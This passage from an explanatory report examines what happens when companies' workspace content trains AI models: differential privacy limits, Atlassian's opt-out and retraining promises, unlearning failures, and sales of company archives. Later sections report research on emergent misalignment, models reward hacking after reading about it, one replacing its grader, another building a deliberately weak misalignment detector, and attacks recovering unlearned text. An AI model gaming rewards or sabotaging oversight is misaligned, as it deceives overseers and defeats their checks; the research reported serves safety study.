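| 5,000 | 50 | No useful limit |

This table leaves out δ, which also grows. For 500 documents, it can be almost 15,000 times as large as for one.

Suppose that without Calder's documents, the vendor's training would have a 0.1% chance of producing a model that reveals offline mode. Adding one document could raise that chance to about 0.101%, and adding all 500 could raise it to almost 15%. These are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower.

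How well a secret is protected depends on how many of the 500 documents contain it. If only three mention Northgate's password, the relevant value is ε = 0.03, which is strong protection. The per-document guarantee is weakest for information that appears throughout a company's content, such as its name, its main product and how the company works.

Kandpal and colleagues found a similar weakness when they fine-tuned their model on the Enron emails with differential privacy set at ε = 2 for each email. The attack's score for detecting a sender fell from 88% to 65%, still well above chance. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the attack found 8.8% of the senders with differential privacy and 4.4% without it.

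A vendor can avoid the problem by treating each tenant's entire content as one unit. It must then limit how much each tenant contributes and usually add more noise. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues wrote that such methods didn't yet work for large language models. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) cites later papers, from 2024 and 2025, on protecting whole users.

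Protecting each tenant still doesn't fully protect a secret that several tenants share. The codename Larkspur, which 60 suppliers know, might appear in 60 tenants' content. With ε = 0.1 for each tenant, ε for all 60 together is 6, which allows the probability of a given output to change by a factor of about 400. Wutschitz and colleagues make the same point about people who work together, since a vendor may not know which of them have written about the same thing.

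### What differential privacy costs

Inan and colleagues protected whole users in one of their Reddit experiments. They saved several versions of the model as training went on:

| ε for each user | Next words predicted correctly | Sequences unique to one user |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 23.7% | 3,757 |
| 26.4 | 21.5% | 30 |
| 6.20 | 20.8% | 11 |
| 4.68 | 19.6% | 5 |
| 3.28 | 14.5% | 0 |

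Even a weak guarantee removed almost all the unique text and lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. Some of the loss at the bottom of the table probably came from shorter training, because the versions with a lower ε were also the earlier ones. The model was tiny by today's standards, and it was trained on data from millions of users. A vendor with a few hundred thousand tenants might lose more accuracy at the same ε.

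Google's VaultGemma shows the cost for a larger model. Google Research's *VaultGemma* introduced it in 2025 as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy, at 1 billion parameters. It was still the privately pretrained model in a November 2026 audit, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026). These are some of its scores in the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025):

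| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, without differential privacy | GPT-2, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers concluded that private training produced models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 somewhat overstates how much private training reduces usefulness, because Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training method.

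VaultGemma's developers found no memorized text when they tested about a million training samples. But the model's differential privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 covers only a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly two pages of text. Repeated sequences count separately, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times. For a customer with 500 sequences, multiplying ε by the number of sequences gives a bound of 1,000, which is too weak to be useful.

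A vendor that uses customers' text only for fine-tuning can start with an ordinary model and apply differential privacy to that step alone. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes a software library from Google, reports that the company has done this internally with models of several billion parameters, but it gives no accuracy figures for them. According to *DP-SelFT* (2026), private fine-tuning still often makes models substantially less useful.

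It can also make them less truthful. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training. They then had it write articles on the same topics and used another model to check what share of its claims were correct:

| Version of GPT-J | AI topics | Science topics |
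|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

With differential privacy at ε = 8, the model gained nothing on AI topics and kept only about a third of the improvement on science. The privacy guarantee covered passages of 512 tokens, so protecting whole tenants would probably reduce performance further. The automatic checker often disagreed with human reviewers, but the reviewers also found more unsupported claims with differential privacy.

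Differential privacy is supposed to stop a model from learning rare facts. Ramesh and colleagues found that the model made up false facts instead of just leaving the rare ones out. They found no significant damage to what the model had learned in its original training. A vendor that wants its assistant to learn only general habits could accept the loss of rare facts, but would still have to check for invented ones.

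### Which design to use

The best choice depends on what the vendor wants the AI to learn:

| Use | Suitable design | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from a company's own pages | Retrieval, with no training on customers' data | Faulty permission checks |
| Learn one company's vocabulary and style | One adapter per tenant, trained on pages that all its staff can open | Too little text from small customers, or turning on the wrong adapter |
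| Learn from restricted pages in a few departments | One adapter for each combination of access rights in use | Cost, and retraining when access changes |
| Rank search results for everyone | A shared model trained on counts, with differential privacy for each tenant | Less accurate results for unusual searches |
| Write text for everyone | A shared model trained on public or purpose-written text | Fewer examples of real office work |

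If a vendor insists on training a shared text generator on customers' tickets, it should use differential privacy with each tenant as the unit of protection, and publish ε, δ and the resulting loss of accuracy. Customers can learn very little from ε unless they know whether it applies to a single ticket or to all of a tenant's data.

Some of the benefits vendors promise don't require training a model that customers share. For example, retrieval or an adapter could be enough for Atlassian's assistant to interpret "ML" the way one company uses it. Calder could therefore ask Atlassian which improvements require training a shared model on Calder's text.

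## Withdrawing content after training

Calder might contribute its tickets for a year and then change its mind, perhaps because Northgate objects. The admin can turn the setting off in a minute. Removing the old tickets is harder, because by then the vendor may have copied them into its datasets and backups and trained several models on them.

### What Atlassian promises to remove

When a customer opts out, or deletes an app or site, Atlassian promises to remove the customer's in-app data from its training datasets within 30 days, and "content attributes", the scores and labels it computed from that data, within 90 days. It also promises to "retrain any models previously trained on that data". But it may keep data that it no longer associates with individual customers, such as common search phrases, for up to seven years.

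Suppose an Enterprise customer turns off both in-app data and metadata on 1 March 2027. Under Atlassian's documentation of June 2026, this should follow:

| Date | What Atlassian does |
|---|---|
| From 1 March 2027 | Stops collecting new data and stops looking for recurring patterns in the old data |
| By 31 March 2027 | Removes the text of tickets and pages from its training datasets |
| By 30 May 2027 | Removes the content attributes |
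| No stated date | Retrains the models |
| For up to seven years | May keep common phrases and other aggregates |

Atlassian doesn't specify when the seven years begin. If they begin with the opt-out, a common phrase could stay until 1 March 2034.

Some press reports gave a 90-day deadline for retraining, but the June documentation applied that limit only to content attributes. The Stack reported the retraining promise without a date. Atlassian's FAQs still included a question about retention in early December 2026. An admin should save a copy of the current answer before relying on any of these periods.

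In its April FAQs, Atlassian instead promised to remove "metadata" within 90 days, which sounds broader than "content attributes". But common phrases are metadata too, and Atlassian may keep those for seven years. It explains in its documentation that data from a longer period helps it learn, for example, which templates and follow-up questions lead to finished work. Keeping "vacation policy" that long is harmless, but opting out comes too late for a codename like Larkspur, which passed the filter because 60 suppliers use it.

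On the Standard plan, Calder can withdraw only its in-app data. Atlassian would presumably keep computing attributes from Calder's new tickets, so the 90-day removal would help only if Calder deleted the app or site, or upgraded to Enterprise.

To keep its 30-day promise, Atlassian has to be able to find Calder's text and remove it, so the de-identified copies must keep some link to Calder until Atlassian aggregates them. Once aggregation breaks that link, Atlassian can no longer identify which text to delete.

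### What other vendors do with old data

Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that after users of its consumer plans opt out, their data stays in models the company has already trained and in training that has started. Anthropic leaves their stored chats out of future training, except that for safety work it may still use chats its safety systems have flagged.

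Anthropic keeps new or resumed chats for five years if a consumer allows training on them and for 30 days otherwise. The difference could matter to an employer whose staff use personal accounts for work. In 2025, Google kept chats from its consumer Gemini app for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them, even if the user deleted them.

Atlassian's promise is unusually generous because it covers the models as well as the data. It is also much harder to keep than Anthropic's, and harder for a customer to check.

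### Why deleting the data leaves the model unchanged

If a company calculates the average of 1,000 salaries, writes it down, and then deletes one salary from the spreadsheet, the written average stays the same. Similarly, the vendor calculates a model's weights from the training data and stores them separately, so deleting Calder's ticket from a dataset doesn't change the weights.

The company could correct its average by subtracting the deleted salary. A vendor can't do this with a model, because each step of training starts from the weights the earlier steps produced. Without Calder's ticket, every later step would have come out slightly differently, so there is no fixed amount to subtract.

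### Retraining all or part of a model

The surest remedy is to go back to a version of the model that wasn't trained on Calder's data and retrain it on everything else. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) calls the cost prohibitive for a large language model trained from scratch. A vendor that fine-tuned someone else's model has a much easier job, because it can start from the original model and repeat only the fine-tuning. Search models usually cost even less to retrain.

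Even so, a vendor is unlikely to retrain for each customer. If 1% of Atlassian's 300,000 customers withdrew in a year, that would average about eight a day. It would make more sense to collect the requests and leave those customers' content out of the next scheduled version of the model. This may be why Atlassian gives no deadline, though it could publish its retraining schedule if it has one.

A vendor can reduce the work by planning for withdrawals before it trains anything:

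1. It divides its customers into, say, 20 groups.
2. It trains a separate model on each group's data.
3. It combines the 20 models, for example by averaging their predictions.
4. When Calder withdraws, it retrains only the model for Calder's group and combines the models again.

One withdrawal then takes about a twentieth of the compute of full retraining. The saving shrinks quickly when withdrawals arrive together, since withdrawals by 20 random customers would affect about 13 of the 20 groups on average. Each model also learns from less data, and the vendor has to store all of them. With one adapter per tenant, the vendor can simply delete Calder's adapter.

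Both kinds of retraining remove only what Calder contributed. If Northgate pasted the same password into its own Jira and left its in-app data setting on, a correctly retrained model could still learn the password.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning methods adjust the existing model instead of training a new one. The oldest approach, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by making the model less likely to predict the next word of a ticket. It has no natural stopping point, so it can continue until the model writes nonsense on every subject.

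Most newer methods therefore balance two goals by minimizing

L_forget + λ × L_retain

L_forget is high while the model still assigns high probability to the unwanted text. L_retain is high when the model gets worse on text it should keep, or when its behavior on that text changes too much. The vendor chooses λ, the weight on L_retain.

Di Gennaro and colleagues' method, MASC, compares each word of the unwanted text with the most likely alternatives. It stops when enough of those words are no longer clearly more likely than the alternatives. The method took 88 seconds on a standard test with invented biographies.

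They also proved a limit on verbatim repetition. If the model gives at least a share 1 − α of a text's T tokens a probability of no more than ρ each, then:

probability of repeating the whole text ≤ ρ^⌈(1−α)T⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the limit for a 50-token passage is about 3 in 100 trillion. For an eight-token password it is 1 in 256, which allows up to a 32% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The true risk may be far lower, but the guarantee is weakest for short secrets. MASC also applies its stopping rule to the average across all unwanted texts, so an individual password might not meet the condition.

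### Compression can bring the text back

Vendors often compress a model before customers use it, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that this could undo unlearning. Models treated with unlearning methods designed to keep them useful retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% after.

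Di Gennaro and colleagues repeated the test with newer methods. These are scores for how closely a model reproduced passages from Harry Potter books, where 100 would be a perfect copy:

| Model | Before compression | After 4-bit compression |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the books | 99.7 | 94.0 |
| Retrained without them | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Unlearned with SimNPO, an earlier method | 0 | 71.3 |
| Unlearned with MASC | 0.9 | 0.9 |

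The retrained model scored about 14 because any fluent continuation shares some words with the original. A score of 0 therefore suggests that SimNPO had kept the text out of the model's answers without removing it from the model, and compression was enough to bring it back.

In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) found a smaller effect when they fine-tuned adapters on a compressed model. After gradient ascent, accuracy on the forgotten questions was 2.8%. Simulated 4-bit compression of the adapter raised that accuracy to 26.2%, but with 8-bit compression it was zero. Their own method kept accuracy on the forgotten questions below 5% at every setting. However, accuracy on questions the model was supposed to remember was only 4.5%, compared with about 52% for gradient ascent, so a vendor couldn't sell the resulting model.

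When the adapter was merged into the main model before the model was compressed to 4 bits, the forgotten answers didn't come back. So a test on one version may not apply to another, and a vendor has to test the version its customers use.

Some removal methods can withstand attempts to recover what was removed. *RepSelect* (2026) removed hazardous biology knowledge from an 8-billion-parameter model, then tried to recover it by compressing the model and by training it further on harmless text. These attacks raised the probability of the forgotten answers by at most 0.1 points. Training on data chosen for relearning was at least as strong an attack as either of these against every method the paper tested.

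### Recovering text with better questions

Many tests of unlearning ask the model a direct question and count a wrong answer as success. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a model can pass such a test and still retain the information. When asked for people's postcodes, one unlearned model gave nonsense and got a perfect score for forgetting, but the researchers recovered 97% of the postcodes from the scores the model gave to possible answers.

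Ordinary users seldom see those scores, but they can rephrase a question. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that, across most of the models it covered, five unlearning methods leaked more on questions that required several steps of reasoning than on direct questions about the same fact. A model that refuses to name Calder's next product might still answer a question about which clinics will no longer need to export their rotas in March.

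Di Gennaro and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat current unlearning methods, including their own, as a reliable privacy guarantee. Unlearning could still be a useful stopgap until the next full retraining, but it is a poor substitute for the retraining Atlassian promised.

### Why old copies of the model matter

Vendors keep old versions of a model so that they can go back if the new one fails. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested what an attacker could do with both versions, even when the developer had properly retrained the new one. The attacker had the first half of each removed news or book passage and tried to reproduce the rest exactly:

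| What the attacker could use | Llama2-7B | Phi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model only | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Old model only | 38.4% | 10.1% |
| Both models | 43.8% | 22.4% |

As Wu and colleagues argue, retraining can make leaks worse if an attacker has both the old and retrained models, because comparing the two can reveal the removed text. But in the case of Llama2-7B, an attacker can get most of the leaked text from the old model alone, and almost nothing from the retrained model alone. The results support retraining and then deleting the old model.

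Unlearning leaves even clearer traces of the removed text. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that needs the model's weights from before and after unlearning, but none of the removed text. A model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and unlearning changes those numbers for tokens in the removed text. The attack uses these changes to pick out a small set of tokens, then builds sentences from them that are much more probable under the old model than the new one. In tests on Llama2-7B with invented biographies, the attack reconstructed 90% to 96% of the removed samples word for word, depending on the unlearning method.

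Outsiders normally can't download a private model's weights, so the main risk comes from employees, intruders and vendors that publish their models. A vendor that keeps an old version should at least restrict who can open it, and a customer should ask when the vendor will delete it.

### Backups, court orders and derived models

Copies of a dataset can also remain outside the training system. Under section 6.2 of Atlassian's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), Atlassian deletes customers' personal data when the agreement ends, but may keep copies under its standard backup and record retention policies. It must keep these copies confidential and can't process them further unless data protection law requires it. The clause doesn't mention models. It covers only personal data, so Calder can't use it to demand the deletion of its plans for offline mode.

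Restoring a backup can bring back content that a customer has withdrawn. A training dataset restored from a February 2027 backup would contain the text of a customer that withdrew in March, unless the vendor keeps a list of withdrawals and reapplies it after the restore.

A court can stop a company from deleting data. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and others wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The order covered chats that users had deleted. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise but not ChatGPT Team, a cheaper business plan. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended that September, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order.

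That order concerned chat logs, not training datasets. But a similar order in a lawsuit over data contribution could require Atlassian to keep Calder's text long after 31 March. Keeping the text as evidence would not give Atlassian permission to train on it.

Derived models are the easiest to overlook. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers, or have a model write synthetic examples for later training. If the first model learned about offline mode, a synthetic ticket might mention it, and a second model could learn it from there. Atlassian's promise covers models "previously trained on that data", but the company could argue that the second model trained only on synthetic tickets. To find such models when a customer leaves, a vendor has to record which models and datasets it made from which others.

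### Regulators' orders to delete models

US regulators have sometimes made companies destroy models. In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The agency alleged that Everalbum had used users' photos to develop face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The order gave the company 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

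In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. The company had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

Both cases involved consumers and alleged violations of the law, so they don't give a business customer the right to have a model deleted whenever it opts out. Everalbum is still a useful precedent because the FTC treated a broken promise to delete data as deceptive. The agency could make the same argument against a vendor that promised to retrain its models and never did. The Everalbum order also set a deadline and required sworn confirmation, while Atlassian's retraining promise includes neither.

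### What evidence to ask for

A customer can't confirm retraining by asking the assistant about its own secrets. A model that never learned them would give the same blank answer as one that merely hides them. The useful evidence is in the vendor's records:

- the date it removed the customer's data from each training dataset, and how it handles backups
- a list of the models it trained on that data, including models and synthetic datasets derived from them
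- for each model, whether it retrained from a version that predates the customer's data or used unlearning
- the training record of the new version, showing that the customer's data is absent
- the date the old version stopped serving customers, and the date the vendor deleted it or will delete it.

If the vendor used unlearning, it should also provide test results for the compressed model that customers use. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) suggests comparing the unlearned model with one that never saw the removed data. The tester gives both models the same small amount of training on related data, then tests them on different questions. If the unlearned model recovers the answers consistently faster, it probably still contains traces of them. The test requires a model that never saw the data, and a vendor that has one might as well deploy it instead.

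Section 7 of Atlassian's addendum gives customers some rights to this kind of information. A customer that signs a non-disclosure agreement can get summaries of audit reports. If those aren't enough, it can send written questions about its personal data, and Atlassian must answer reasonable ones. The right doesn't clearly extend to questions about product plans, so Calder should ask about the tickets that name Tom and Northgate's office manager.

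Customers can use the right to written answers only once every 12 months. If Calder opts out on 1 March and asks in April, Atlassian can truthfully reply that it hasn't retrained yet, and Calder may have to wait a year to ask again. Calder would do better to ask support informally for the retraining date and make the formal request after that date.

A customer can audit Atlassian on site if the written answers don't settle the matter, or if the law or a regulator requires it. The customer pays for the audit and normally has to give 60 days' notice, which makes it unrealistic for a firm of 40 people. Audits are allowed only during the term of the agreement, so a larger customer that plans to leave Atlassian should opt out and get its answers before it leaves.

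## Testing what a model learns from how an organization works

Even if Atlassian removes every ticket Calder wrote and retrains its models, the new versions can learn the same habits from other companies' records. Other engineers also close tickets without testing, as Tom does. In many workplaces, managers approve releases after they have gone out, reviewers accept changes they haven't read, and support staff mark requests as solved because a response-time target is about to expire. A model trained on these companies' records can learn both the rules on their wikis and how people actually worked.

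The usual protections for secrets do little to stop a model from learning an organization's bad habits. Deleting a person's name from a record leaves the words "closed without testing" in place. Rare-phrase filters and differential privacy both preserve patterns that many customers share, which may include bad habits.

### The missing study

No published study appears to have trained a model on real workspace content and measured whether it learned the organization's habits, so all the evidence is indirect. It comes from experiments that used other kinds of data or had other goals.

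*CustomIR* (2025) used data suited to this kind of test, fine-tuning search models on 10,077 Enron emails and 1,678 Slack messages from a company called Valkyrie, but it measured only how well the models found messages. The memorization studies that used Enron's emails looked for phone numbers and names. Researchers could reuse those emails to test whether a model learns a company's working habits, although Enron, which collapsed in an accounting fraud, was not a typical workplace.

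*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) looked at norms but not where they came from. It asked models which workplace emails they preferred and scored the emails for tact. In one scenario, half of the emails that the stronger models preferred scored above 4.25, while emails written by people averaged 3.04. Models therefore have preferences about office behavior before a vendor trains them on customers' content. Training on real emails might make them blunter, but a tester would have to measure each model before training to find out.

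A model that has learned an organization's habit might be able to describe it, imitate it when drafting a ticket, or act on it as an agent with permission to close tickets. The main concern is that a model will act on the habit, but being able to describe it could be useful, since an assistant that knows approvals often arrive late could remind people to ask earlier.

### Narrow training that changed behavior broadly

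In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers call this effect "emergent misalignment". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to 48 questions registered in advance.

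When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared. The model seems to have learned from the code's apparent purpose as well as the code itself. Workspace content often includes similar context. If Calder's review of an outage reads "we skipped the test and it cost us a weekend", a model could learn to avoid skipping tests. But a vendor that cuts pages into short pieces might separate the shortcut from the criticism of it.

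Domingues and colleagues tested 13 datasets of this kind on eight models with public weights. They measured eight types of bad behavior with 3,202 test items, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers suspect their training method altered less of the Qwen model than of the others, so its low score may not mean it is immune.

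Their results also show that a test can easily miss a change. After training on insecure code, the eight models had a misalignment rate of zero on Betley and colleagues' original eight questions, but their answers to other questions became more discriminatory. Deception rose more than any other behavior in nine of the 13 datasets. This is relevant to workplaces because backdating an approval so that it appears to come before the release is also deception.

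Workspace content differs from these datasets because it is mostly harmless, people wrote most of it, and the bad examples are scattered. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, tested conditions closer to these. Models trained on text written by people became broadly misaligned only if they had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect synthetic answers, misalignment depended on the share of incorrect ones. In a model already trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment.

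Other results are less reassuring about mixed data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) added unrelated chats to bad financial, medical and sports advice. The chats slightly reduced misalignment in some cases but didn't eliminate it, and the subject of the advice mattered much more than the mixing. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed insecure code with examples of helpful, honest behavior and found that misalignment could remain but appear only in certain contexts. On some questions, misalignment was worst when insecure code made up an intermediate share of the data.

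The low share of bad examples in workspace content should help, but a vendor can't assume it solves the problem. A model might follow policy in a chat window but revert to bad habits when it works inside a ticket that looks like its training data.

Deciding which examples are bad is also harder for workspace content. A ticket closed without testing might show carelessness, or the engineer might have fixed a typo that needed no test. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) criticizes earlier research for sorting data into benign and malign, and asks which individual examples cause the broad effect.

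### Documents about gaming the measure

A support team that closes unsolved tickets to meet a target is gaming its measure of success. When an AI model does something similar, such as passing a test by tampering with it, researchers call it "reward hacking".

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* tested whether a model would game its rewards more often after reading about the behavior. Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic generated two sets of invented documents, one describing a Claude that often games its rewards and the other a Claude that never does. Neither set contained examples of the behavior. The researchers continued training several models on one set or the other, then gave them office-like tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults.

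| Model | Reward hacking before | After documents about a Claude that cheats | After documents about a Claude that never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

One other model in the series showed no increase. The cheating documents also led Haiku to attempt a cruder trick, replacing the code that graded its answers, in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% without the documents. The researchers then gave the model realistic training of the kind that turns a raw model into an assistant, and the attempts fell to zero or nearly zero. Some milder effects, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, remained but were much weaker.

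In a further experiment, models that had read the cheating documents behaved well after ordinary training. But when the researchers put them in an environment that rewarded cheating, they reasoned about maximizing rewards much more than models that hadn't read the documents. A vendor that trains on tickets and later rewards its agent for closing tickets might see a similar effect.

Hu and colleagues call their work preliminary and describe the large volume of text it used as a key limitation. The cheating set had about 150 million tokens, and the models trained on it three times. If an average ticket had 500 tokens, the set would equal 300,000 tickets on a single theme. The documents also described the model itself, whereas Calder's tickets describe Tom. Workspace content could have more influence in one respect, because it contains examples of the behavior as well as descriptions.

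*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested what happens when other text surrounds such documents. Its synthetic documents were meant to stop reward hacking from leading to other bad behavior, but models trained on them scored higher on misalignment than models that weren't. The score rose slightly when the researchers reduced the documents' share of the training text from half to 10% and then to 1%, or about 1,500 documents. A small share may be enough to have an effect, but since reducing the share didn't weaken the effect, something other than the documents' content might have caused it.

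### Facts and traits that nobody wrote down

Nobody has written on Calder's wiki that Friday approvals are a formality, but a model might infer it if hundreds of tickets show an approval four minutes after the release.

Models can make this kind of inference in simple cases. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which a model was trained on distances between places and inferred the location of an unnamed place. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* describes models that were fine-tuned on facts from a particular century and then reasoned as if it were that century, even on other subjects.

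In those experiments, all the clues pointed to the same answer. A vendor's dataset combines data from companies that approve releases beforehand, afterwards or not at all, and the vendor's filters may remove dates or separate a ticket from the record of the release. A model trained on it would probably miss a habit specific to Calder, but would be more likely to infer one common to thousands of companies, because the clues to it would be consistent.

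A model can also pick up a trait from data that never mentions it, an effect called "subliminal learning". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instructed one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers, and it sometimes became fond of cats too. The effect has appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

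This research gives little reason to think that text written by people passes on their traits through unrelated details such as ticket numbers. But AI assistants now draft some tickets and pages. If a vendor trains its next model on text that its last model wrote for customers, a quirk of the old model might carry over through harmless sentences that a filter would not remove. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is right, vendors that fine-tune with LoRA adapters have the most reason to check for it.

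### The market in company archives

AI developers are buying records of work to teach agents how people do their jobs. Many use them to build "reinforcement learning gyms", simulated workplaces where an agent practices tasks and gets a reward for completing them. TechSpot reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending up to $1 billion on such environments. The Information reported that annualized revenue at Fleet, which builds copies of programs such as Salesforce and Excel for agents to practice on, grew from $1 million to more than $60 million in less than a year.

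Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells a simulated business to AI labs, told Forbes that the labs need real-world "noise" to test models accurately (reproduced in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*). That noise presumably includes late approvals and tickets closed to meet a target.

SimpleClosure, the best-known broker, helps startups shut down and says AI labs are among the most active buyers of what those startups leave behind. It had arranged nearly 100 data sales by April. By October, its sales platform had handled more than 150, and 47% of the company's deals included code or data, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). Another broker, Protege, handled at least $100 million of data deals in the first part of 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025, according to *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026),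 from the Chinese news service 财联社. SpaceX has also discussed buying defunct startups' records to train its Grok models, according to Constantin's *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (2026).

The largest reported sale is of records from Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* lists 667,563 IT tickets among them. Brokers are also pitching sales to companies by email, as WIRED found in an investigation summarized in Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). Prices vary widely:

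| Sale or offer | Material | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical SimpleClosure deal, to April 2026 | Slack, email, documents, code | $10,000 to $100,000 | TechSpot |
| A closed crypto startup | Google, Notion, Figma and Slack data | About $15,000 expected, plus $25,000 for code | Newsroom America |
| cielo24, a captioning company | 13 years of Slack, Jira, email and files | "Hundreds of thousands of dollars" | beSpacific |
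| Warmly, a startup that was being acquired | Slack, Asana, GitHub, files, meeting transcripts | Up to $300,000, refused | 财联社 |
| Brokers' pitches to companies | Documents, email, Slack, tickets | $350,000 to $1.8 million | Newsroom America |
| Spirit Airlines | 100 million emails, 500 million Teams messages, other records | $10 million | The Next Web |

Google's price for the Spirit records comes to less than two cents per message, even if the entire price is attributed to the messages. Archives from health and finance companies fetch especially high prices, according to heise online's *Lucrative internal data*, and records in those industries are likely to be the most sensitive.

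Sellers respond to privacy concerns by promising to remove personal details, and SimpleClosure says it does this before any sale. The former chief executive of cielo24 told Forbes she liked the idea that the company's data could "live on and help other people". Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objected that workplace messages are about "identifiable people". Landymore reports in *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* that even Protege's chief executive, Bobby Samuels, warned that poorly anonymized data could leak into a model's output.

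The union for Spirit's flight attendants argued in court that the sale protected customers better than employees, whose data was more confidential (Hong, 2026, *‘Adding insult to injury’*). The union's president added that Spirit still owed the flight attendants holiday and sick pay. Google answered that it would receive no personal information, because another company would de-identify the data first. But The Next Web found that, under the sale agreement, Google could choose that company and would pay for its work.

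In response to the objections, Google agreed to leave out health data, drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. It also promised not to re-identify anyone and accepted a review by an independent assessor chosen together with the union. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November, and a judge approved the sale eight days later (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). A lawyer for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which supported the flight attendants in court, still doubts that anonymizing the data can fully solve the privacy problem, according to EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*.

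De-identification was not meant to remove habits, and the Spirit agreement requires the records to stay linked, which would reveal them. A buyer can follow a ticket to the emails about it, the code change that fixed it and the result. Linked records can show a model that an approval came after the release, which a single ticket might not. Leaving out disciplinary records protects staff, but it could also remove evidence that Spirit punished some of the shortcuts shown in the remaining records.

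The reward also affects what an agent learns in a gym. If a simulated help desk rewards an agent each time a ticket's status changes to "closed", the agent could learn to close tickets early even if the original staff never did. Anthropic has found that a model that learns to cheat in training can start to misbehave in other ways. The Decoder reports that one such model produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment. Standard corrective training made it behave well in chats, but it remained misaligned in programming work.

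Landymore asks whether the records of failed companies are the best preparation for business success. Many startups fail because they run out of money, which is weak evidence of how carefully they reviewed code. But the records from their last few months might be less typical if the remaining staff skipped reviews because half the team had left.

No company has released tests comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives, according to MIT Technology Review. The high prices show that developers expect real records to help, but not whether the records do help, let alone which habits models learn from them.

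### Text that outsiders plant

An organization's habits enter training data unintentionally, but someone could also write text specifically to change a model. Outsiders write many help desk tickets, and anyone can open a free Atlassian account, where in-app data contribution is on by default. An outsider could therefore add text to Atlassian's training data if Atlassian's filters let it through.

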